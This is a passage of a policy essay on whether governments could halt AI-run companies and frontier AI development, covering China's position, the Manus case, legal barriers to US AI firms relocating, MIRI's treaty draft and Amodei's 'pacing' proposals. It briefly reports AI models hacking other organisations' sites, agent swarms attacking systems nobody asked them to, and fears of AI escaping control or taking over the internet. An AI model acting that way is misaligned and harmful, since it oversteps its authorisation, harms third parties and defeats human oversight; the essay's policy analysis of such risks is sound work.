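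Some recent signs suggest that China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. In November 2026, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

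An essay does not commit the Party to anything, and safety standards fall far short of a halt. American accounts of Xi's position also conflict. In September Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that China would refuse every joint development halt, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would stop AI from running companies.

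### If AI already ran the economy

Most of this debate is about building stronger AI. People fear even a short halt to development because AI might soon speed up its own improvement, making a lead of a few months permanent. Halting only the operation of AI-run firms would not by itself carry the same risk, because the state could keep its models, research and military AI. It would lose only the extra output those firms produce.

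That loss would still add up. Suppose an economy grew by 2% a year under an operating halt while a rival with AI-run firms grew by 5%. The rival would gain about 9% on it in three years and about a third in ten. These growth rates are invented, and a larger difference would widen the gap much faster. But a government could monitor the gap and lift the halt if it became too wide, though it might not be able to do so after a sudden breakthrough abroad.

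Anthropic gives a good reason to take the slower loss seriously. It treats domestic adoption of AI as a separate part of the competition, and thinks a country with slightly weaker models could gain the advantage by adopting them faster. An operating halt would hold back adoption at home, however good the country's models were. The claim that the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards also applies fairly well here, because firms that do most of the world's trade can usually influence its terms.

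The critics' evidence about China is less reassuring for an operating halt. If Beijing cares more about using AI in industry than about building superintelligence, it might give up relatively little by joining a development halt, but an operating halt would conflict with its main AI strategy. China would have a strong reason to refuse a joint operating halt, and could gain a good deal if the United States imposed one alone.

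Threatening sabotage would also be less useful against a state that refused to halt its AI-run companies. It is easier to imagine one state disabling another's giant training project than shutting down thousands of companies spread across many data centers. If those companies supplied people's food and wages, attacking them would look much more like an act of war, so the threat would be harder to believe.

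A unilateral operating halt has one advantage over a unilateral development halt because it can protect people at home even if no rival joins. Superintelligence that escaped control abroad could threaten everyone, including people in a country that had stopped building it. The harm from AI-run firms would often be more local, as with the land and water they exhaust in Critch's story. A state that closed its own AI-run firms could save its land and much of its water, though pollution from a rival's factories would still reach it. In Critch's story, a shutdown becomes impossible because people depend on AI-run firms for their living. The state could also prevent that dependence, as long as it did not buy what its people needed from AI-run firms abroad.

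## The case that a powerful state could keep its AI firms from leaving

The claim that AI-run firms would move abroad assumes that their government would let them go. Anders Woodruff rejects that assumption for the largest American AI developers in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He argues that the president could use existing law to stop a frontier company, one that builds the most capable models, from leaving, and probably would.

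Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's power, perhaps because of political turmoil or strict federal rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. Reincorporating abroad would achieve little if it kept renting American data centers, because the government could still enforce its rules through their owners.

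### Powers the president already has

Export controls on advanced chips cover moving them as well as selling them. If a company shipped its own used chips from a data center in Texas to one it owned in France, that would count as an export, and the president could forbid it. The president can also add items to the controlled list without asking Congress.

A different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A payment between two Americans would normally fall outside the act, but a company moving to another country would almost certainly have to deal with foreigners. Woodruff thinks that the government could use the act to hold back funds, equipment and model weights, and that losing American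 control of frontier AI would probably qualify as a threat. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

Woodruff thinks the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs poses little obstacle, because a tariff is a tax and a ban on a transaction is not. He may be right, but no frontier company has tried to leave, so no court has had to decide how far the act's powers extend.

Model weights are the hardest asset for a state to keep in the country. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that export rules currently cover them. The emergency act might, but the president would have to use it before anyone copied the weights abroad. Woodruff replies in effect that the theft would be discovered, since a very capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious, and the company's leaders could be arrested. The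 threat of arrest might deter them, but arresting them after the theft would not recover the weights.

### The cost of leaving anyway

A company might abandon what it could not move and start again abroad. Woodruff expects that it would then lose its place among the leading developers unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centers that AI developers use, and almost all of their AI data centers are in the United States, though Woodruff concedes that he found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is. The US government could also press chipmakers not to sell the company replacement chips.

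American sanctions would also cut a departing company off from almost every major bank in the world, because those banks want to do business in the United States. The company would then find it hard even to pay salaries. Investors are concentrated in the United States too. According to figures from the data company Crunchbase, cited by a LessWrong commenter, American venture capital totaled $340 billion in 2025, about 60% of the world total, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

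Staff could leave more easily. Some have already left American labs for Mistral, a French AI company, and the US government did not object. Woodruff accepts this, but doubts that staff who leave could catch up without the weights, money and chips they left behind.

A whole company also could not leave unnoticed, because the move would involve hundreds or thousands of employees. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions. Any American bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would be breaking the law too.

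These costs would deter a company that could keep operating at home. But a development halt would prevent a company that existed to build stronger models from doing so at home, so it might prefer even a much smaller business abroad. The government would then rely more on physically stopping the chips from leaving and freezing the money, and less on the company deciding that leaving wasn't worthwhile.

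### Whether a president would use them

Woodruff compares the likely shock of an AI firm leaving the United States to that of Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI plan treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and the Biden administration briefly had a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the country. He thinks the US government would act even if the destination were an ally. It has forced foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, and it has used secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with a target, to make Europeans comply with its sanctions on Iran.

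A commenter asked how this fits with a president who has gone out of his way to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Woodruff replies that those sales are weak evidence against his view, because they earn profits for American companies and because Washington can stop them later but would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

Woodruff's forecast of a political uproar is less secure than the legal argument. A sudden departure probably would cause one, but a company that put each new data center in an allied country over several years would give officials no single moment to react to. Another commenter observed that after about two years, the location of today's chips matters less than where the next ones go. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and thinks the company would still find it very hard to cut its ties to American banks and cloud providers.

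If he is right, an American developer's threat to leave the United States is mostly empty. But export controls could not stop a developer from withdrawing from a foreign market, as OpenAI threatened to do in Europe in 2023.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold offer a more general way to think about what happens after a government makes a rule. They model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns:

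1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. Each company complies or evades.
3. If companies evade, the government tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company that finds the market no longer worth the trouble withdraws from it.

Companies are more likely to comply when they would lose more by evading, or when they fear the government will escalate later. Evasion persists when a government lacks the technical ability or political will to close loopholes, and closing them often requires help from other countries.

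An invented example shows how the steps depend on each other. Suppose complying costs a company $50 million a year, and evading costs nothing if the government tolerates it but $200 million if the government pursues the company. Evading is cheaper if the company thinks the chance of pursuit is below one in four, since a quarter of 200 is 50. If the company earns only $30 million a year in that market before these costs and thinks pursuit is likely, it leaves.

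An operating halt is an extreme case, because obeying could force the brake-parts maker to close. A fine would not change its decision much, since it could hardly lose more than its whole business, so the government would have to prosecute the owners or take control of the factory.

### Selling to a large market

A state with many rich customers can influence companies it has no other power over by requiring them to follow its rules if they want to sell there. When the European Union required USB-C charging ports, Apple switched to them worldwide. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which a company adopts the strictest market's standard everywhere because making several versions would cost more.

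Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI regulation will work the same way soon. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. The same researchers say that technology companies avoided enforcement of EU privacy law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator, which came to serve the industry it was supposed to police.

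The Irish case is the most worrying for a country trying to halt AI-run firms, because the companies stayed in Ireland and the law did not bind them. If an AI-run firm withdraws from a country, that country loses the firm's products but has at least stopped it from operating there.

The researchers expect countries to set their own AI policies and cooperate only where it benefits them, but there is some evidence of convergence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that bills in several American states share core priorities with rules abroad, above all that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Similar rules give a developer less reason to move. But publishing a framework is easy compared with stopping work, so agreement on publishing is weak evidence that countries would agree on stopping.

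A government would also find it harder to restrict market access over AI management than over charger design. A customs officer can see a USB-C port but can't tell by looking at a brake pad whether it came from an AI-run factory, so the government would have to find out how each foreign supplier makes its decisions. If it could, the threat of a ban would be serious, because the parts maker sells half its output at home and would lose those sales if it moved abroad and the ban held.

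### China and Manus

The best recent test is Manus, a company that had already left China. It makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as research with little human input. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny reports that the headquarters and core employees also moved, so the relocation was not just on paper.

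Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials soon began a review. In March they called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo the deal. O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, apparently to stress that a Singapore registration made no difference.

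When China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, it was unclear how Meta could reverse the deal, Gordon reported in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026), but Meta did reverse it. From the beginning of June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Tencent and other earlier shareholders then bought Manus back for $2 billion, a person close to the company told Caixin (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus became independent again on September 1, with its founders in charge.

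In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent. It has also considered forming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing, although that process will not start before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

Bayern and LoPucki thought a company could escape a rule if a single jurisdiction was willing to accept it. Singapore was willing to accept Manus, but that did not protect the deal. China had the founders within reach, a claim on technology that Manus had developed there, and Chinese investors ready to buy the company back, so it did not need to control chips or banks. An AI-run firm might not depend on any founder, but a government could put similar pressure on its owners.

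However, China reversed only a change of ownership. Manus kept selling AI agents throughout, and its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to about $500 million by June. Beijing showed that it could decide who owned a company that had moved abroad, but it did not try to stop the company from operating, which would have been a closer test of whether a state could halt AI-run companies.

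### Beijing's new rules

China has since tried to catch such cases earlier. Rules that took effect on July 1 extend official supervision over the whole life of an overseas investment and explicitly link it to national security for the first time, according to Lim and Loo's *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (2026). The rules also bar companies from passing restricted technology abroad through training or by sending staff across borders (China Money Network, *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors*, 2026). A further rule in October required investors to report foreign demands to hand over technology or sell their stakes.

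The government also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies that month. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The draft leaves some online services outside the controls on large models (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026), so a foreign company might still be able to use a Chinese model online even if it could not take the model out of China. Export rules also cannot recall weights that Chinese labs have already published.

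People disagree about how much this will keep companies from leaving. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. But advisers and entrepreneurs who spoke to Lim and Loo thought Chinese companies would keep expanding through Singapore, though they expected delays in sensitive industries. One said that founders there already knew they had to obey Chinese law on talent and data. Beijing still wants its companies to sell abroad, and it seems to be setting conditions on leaving more than forbidding it.

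### Thousands of companies instead of a few

Woodruff's argument concerns a handful of closely watched AI developers. An operating halt would apply to a much larger group of companies, most of which would not develop AI. The parts maker could download an open-weight model in another country and rent enough compute there to run it. It owns no chips that export controls could block, has no secret weights to smuggle, and might leave without any press coverage.

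A government could still use emergency powers to act against an AI-run company through its bank, but the bank would have to know which of its customers were run by AI, and its ownership records might not show that. With thousands of companies to check, many would probably leave before the government identified them.

Keeping the large AI developers from leaving would indirectly help a state halt AI-run firms. Many of these firms might rent their models from a few American companies, as the Stockholm café does from Google. If those developers stayed, the government could order them to stop serving AI-run firms, including ones that had moved abroad. The order would not affect firms that used open-weight models, and firms that rented their models could switch to a foreign developer if one had a good enough model.

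### Countries with less reach

Few other governments could do what Woodruff describes. If a Swedish AI company moved to Canada, Sweden could seize whatever it left behind and prosecute owners who stayed, but it could not shut the company out of American banks or data centers without Washington's help. The European Union could threaten to shut the company out of a much larger market, but it also depends heavily on American cloud providers.

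China comes closer to keeping its firms from leaving, though Manus is only one example and the outcome depended partly on its founders going to Beijing when officials called them. A state's size also affects where its companies can safely go. Singapore said the affair had broken no local law and that it respected each country's security concerns, according to a headline linked from Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Moving there did not protect Manus from Chinese officials, though it might protect a company that had left Sweden from Swedish ones.

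### Holding a company without halting it

Even in the United States, the laws that could keep a company in the country do not give the government the power to stop its work. Export controls and the emergency act mostly govern what crosses the border or involves foreigners, so a government that wanted people to make a company's business decisions again would need some other legal authority. Woodruff himself thinks blocking a departure would be much easier than nationalising a developer, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired.

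A state's motive for keeping AI companies from leaving also affects whether it would halt them. Woodruff is confident that Washington would block a departure mainly because it wants to keep America's lead in AI, which would also make it reluctant to order a halt. A government frightened of AI might instead block departures to prevent a dangerous company from starting again elsewhere. China's commerce ministry listed keeping AI under human control among the aims of its draft export rules, but those rules restrict what leaves the country, and Chinese companies could go on using the same technology at home.

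## The case that states could halt together

Even if a country stopped its AI-run companies from relocating, rival states would still be running their own. Supporters of a joint halt think these states continue mainly because each fears being the only one to stop. If so, the obstacle is the lack of an agreement, which governments could negotiate.

The proposals so far range from a treaty that could hold back stronger AI for decades to one company's promise to wait two weeks.

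### A treaty against superintelligence

Proposals for a treaty predate the alarm of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, later drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a group of states that limits the size of AI training runs and restricts dangerous research. Members would have to check on each other, because the drafters do not expect them to trust one another. The halt would last until AI could advance without risking extinction,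 geopolitical instability or misuse, which might take decades.

The first article of MIRI's draft agreement contains three main commitments. Each party agrees not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. Parties must also help, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures to prevent countries outside the agreement from building it. Only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

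The second commitment is stricter than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others acquire them. The drafters thought a similar promise would be too weak for superintelligence, because they believe that building it even once, anywhere, could be fatal. The second and third commitments both target hold-outs. If the members could enforce the rule, a developer that wanted to leave a member state would have trouble finding a country where it could use large numbers of chips without supervision.

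A government might hesitate to give up a technology for decades, so *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This would make an agreement easier to sign, but also easier to abandon. North Korea invoked a similar clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### Why one laboratory's pause achieves little

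AI companies have asked for the ability to slow down together if they need to, which is weaker than a treaty. The clearest early statement of this was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They reported that Anthropic was handing more and more of its AI development to AI. They thought that with enough compute, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

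*The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Clark and Favaro as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They did not call for an immediate pause, but they promised to help build systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed.

One practical reason for laboratories to stop together is that rivals would race ahead of any laboratory that stopped alone, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). That laboratory would lose customers and technical ground, and somebody else would build the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic's proposed pause is therefore conditional, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, so both the United States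 and China would have to take part.

A company can still pause training briefly on its own. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington. Those pauses were long enough to deal with a known problem, but the one Clark and Favaro had in mind would have to last until safety research and society caught up with the technology. A company could fall far behind in that time.

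The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which AI company employees published in July, made the same request of the US government. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The blogger Zvi defended preparing early in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argued that if governments and companies wait until they need to slow down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

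IFP, an American think tank, has turned the request into specific recommendations. It wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work on verification together. This preparation would cost little compared with a halt, and would help even governments that hope never to order one.

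States would still have to decide when to stop. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on brakes they can enforce. She thinks this could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

### Amodei's four levels of agreement

The proposal that got the most attention came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

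Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. But he defines "pacing" as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and says it does not mean halting training. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him about pacing and also said it did not mean stopping.

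His plan begins at home, with outside evaluators who would work inside each company and have nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the possible international agreements, starting with the one Amodei thinks most feasible:

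1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, which Amodei calls full pacing or even a "pause".

Amodei argues that a speed limit would give up little strategic advantage, since AI would still progress "somewhat fast". He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces when they agreed to those caps, whereas a speed limit on AI could preserve one country's lead.

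Only the fourth level comes close to a development halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be very beneficial, companies can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. The sequel is mainly about American legislation, but it also commits Anthropic to a small experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

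Some people who share his fears found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would delay that by at most 84 days.

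### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably require China's agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

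Lifland is therefore willing to start with a unilateral halt, which most of the companies' proposals avoid. The risk depends on how long the negotiations that follow take. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took about two and a half years, far longer than the lead of six to nine months that David Sacks attributed to the United States. But the halt could end before the new negotiations do.

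MIRI's treaty is one of the two deals Lifland would accept. The other is Plan A, which his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan A, the United States and China would forbid letting AI-driven research set off a rapid intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Data centers that train the most advanced models would publish their methods. Companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability, which might make the deal more attractive to a country that is behind.

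### A limit on new data centers

The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder agreement that might be easier to negotiate. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each could build (a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor). According to the post, recursive self-improvement would need a huge amount of extra computing capacity, so even a rough limit would delay it significantly. Large data centers are hard to hide because they are visible from space and use so much power. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more to serve their own populations.

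The post also argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies could spend less on new capacity and earn more from what they already have, as long as they all slowed down together. It concedes that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, but argues that a managed fall now would be better than a worse one later.

Companies could still advance under a cap. Newer chips can do more work with the same electricity, and a company could switch an existing data center from serving customers to research. A cap on new construction would also preserve any lead in capacity a country already had, unless the limits were set to offset it. The American and Chinese limits might therefore have to differ, which would make them harder to negotiate.

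### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because it would let a handful of powerful laboratories in one country decide how fast the technology should advance. He particularly disliked that the US government might exempt them from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such arrangements. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

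These are reasonable worries, since a limit that all companies obey favors the ones already ahead. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies. Altman replied in part that OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution thinks outside evaluation will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they make firm, public commitments.

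The charge that calls for a slowdown are commercially motivated is weaker than it first appears. A slowdown could protect a leading company, but it could also cost that company a great deal. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, and Altman has said that the measures he wants are expensive. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call even though his company competes with Anthropic, although he also rents data center capacity to it. The charge hardly applies to MIRI, which has no model to sell and wants governments to write the rules. The advocates' motives are also weak evidence about whether a joint halt would work.

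Others doubt that a halt is needed or likely. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the world's current state.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises a separate objection to Amodei's coalition of democracies. It argues that a failure to control AI would harm members and non-members alike, so a closed group of states is the wrong basis for preventing it. A coalition could still be a useful start, since the companies with the most capable models are in one democratic country. But it would leave out China, the country that opponents of a halt worry about most.

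### How people in China have responded

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) disagrees with some observers who read Beijing's harsh response to Amodei's essay as a rejection of any cooperation on safety. The official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others describe China, and only touched on pacing. Beijing had made no official statement when Altman, Anthropic's executives and the company employees raised the possibility of a slowdown in June and July, though Chinese media covered them. It reacted within days to Amodei's essay, which combined pacing with tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

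The contrast suggests that Beijing may object more to the terms on offer than to slowing down. The evidence is limited, though, because the September essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements, and official silence in the summer was not agreement.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that some technology and policy experts in China doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, much like critics in the United States. A few influential policy experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI and interested in pacing as a response, but this interest is still far from government policy.

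The Fudan analysis accepts that a useful pause would need both countries, but treats Anthropic's concern with safety as part of its long-term positioning. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, went further, arguing that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. Qi writes for the state-run *Global Times*, which has reason to choose experts who agree with the government. But American politicians have made statements that these experts can cite. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China.

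Amodei replies that America needs a lead to slow down safely, and that chip controls protect that lead. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He recommends an agreement that binds both countries, backed by an American threat to punish refusal. Plan A would offer China more by letting companies in several countries catch up.

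### What Trump and Xi agreed

AI was at the top of the agenda before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in the AI talks, had already said "We can't pause".

In his second essay, Amodei cites a White House fact sheet on the state visit and welcomes the steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Washington had also announced an official dialogue on AI. These arrangements would let the two governments warn each other and keep talking, but they do not limit how either country trains or uses AI. After the visit, however, Trump said that the United States should not work with China on AI.

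He sounded different after he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed their countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account of the meeting, the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

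The two meetings therefore led to better communication and some vague spoken promises, but no halt. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A narrow agreement on AI might likewise come fairly soon, while a limit on development might take much longer.

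### What would happen to companies already run by AI

None of these proposals would require people to take back management of a company, so the brake-parts maker could keep its AI managers under any of them. MIRI's draft explicitly preserves access to current, safe AI applications. Amodei's speed limit would slow the creation of new models, and Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research on future models.

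Some of the proposals might increase the number of AI-run firms. The data center cap is meant partly to give businesses time to catch up with what AI can already do. Plan A would allow progress to continue until superintelligence arrived around 2040, and models good enough to run most companies would presumably appear well before then. Stopping training would also free up compute to serve customers, and the effect could be large. As an invented example, suppose a country used 40% of its AI compute for training and research and 60% to serve customers. If it stopped all training and research and used those chips for customers instead, the capacity available to them would rise by two-thirds.

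A halt that left people with useful AI makes sense if superintelligence is the main danger, because it would be easier to accept. Such a halt would not help the citizens in Critch's story 1c, who already depend on automated companies and want to shut them down.

A few of the measures could still make an operating halt easier. If only parties to MIRI's treaty could operate large numbers of AI chips, an AI-run firm would have fewer places to relocate. But supervisors would mainly look for dangerous training, and might not notice that one of a data center's many customers was using AI to run a factory. Plan A would keep data centers that serve customers private, so its inspectors would learn even less. A cap on new data centers could make compute more expensive and slow the spread of AI-run firms, but it would not close any of those firms.

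Wachter suggests that national governments could limit the electricity and water that data centers use. This could affect existing firms because it would restrict running AI as well as developing it. But a general limit would apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to an AI-run company.

The closest model for a joint halt on operating AI-run companies comes from military policy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* predicts that a freeze on AI would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating. It recommends limits on the most dangerous uses, including a binding rule requiring meaningful human control over lethal decisions. Such a rule would apply to AI that armies already have, and resembles what Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to. A similar rule for business would require people to make a company's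 main decisions.

The Institute argues that the limits it recommends would benefit each country whatever its rivals did. That is plausible for weapons, because an army has its own reasons to want control over who it kills. It is less plausible for companies, because a country that put people back in charge of its factories might gain some safety but could lose sales to one that did not.

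## What tax havens show about firms that move on paper

A tax haven is a country or territory that taxes foreign companies' profits very lightly. Companies have moved profits to havens on paper for decades, so havens offer the best evidence of how well moving on paper works against a government. Governments lose a lot of tax revenue this way, but most of the business behind the profits stays where it was.

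### How a company books its profit abroad

Suppose the brake-parts maker earns $100 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 25%, so it owes $25 million. It then sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax and sells it the company's patents and the software that runs the factory. The factory operates as before, but now pays the subsidiary $80 million a year to use the patents and software. That payment counts as a cost at home, so the factory reports a profit of only $20 million and pays $5 million in tax. The subsidiary pays $4 million, which brings the company's total tax down from $25 million to $9 million.

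Economists call this profit shifting. A company can also shift profits by adjusting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other for goods, or by having a subsidiary in a haven lend to the rest of the group at high interest. Governments try to limit this with the arm's-length principle, which requires subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would. A tax inspector can compare the price of steel with the market price, but has little to compare the $80 million with, because nobody else sells the parts maker's software.

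### How much profit moves, and how little else

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated profit shifting by comparing companies' profits with the wages they paid. In 2015, local firms in havens made about 34 cents of profit for every dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms there made $2.77. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms made $8. In countries with higher taxes, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. The paper assumed that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in each haven would be only as profitable as local firms, and it counted any excess as shifted profit.

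By this measure, multinationals shifted $616 billion to havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. The share was 22% under less generous assumptions and 43% under more generous ones. A separate calculation, based on unusually large payments to havens for services, royalties and interest, gave a total of $646 billion.

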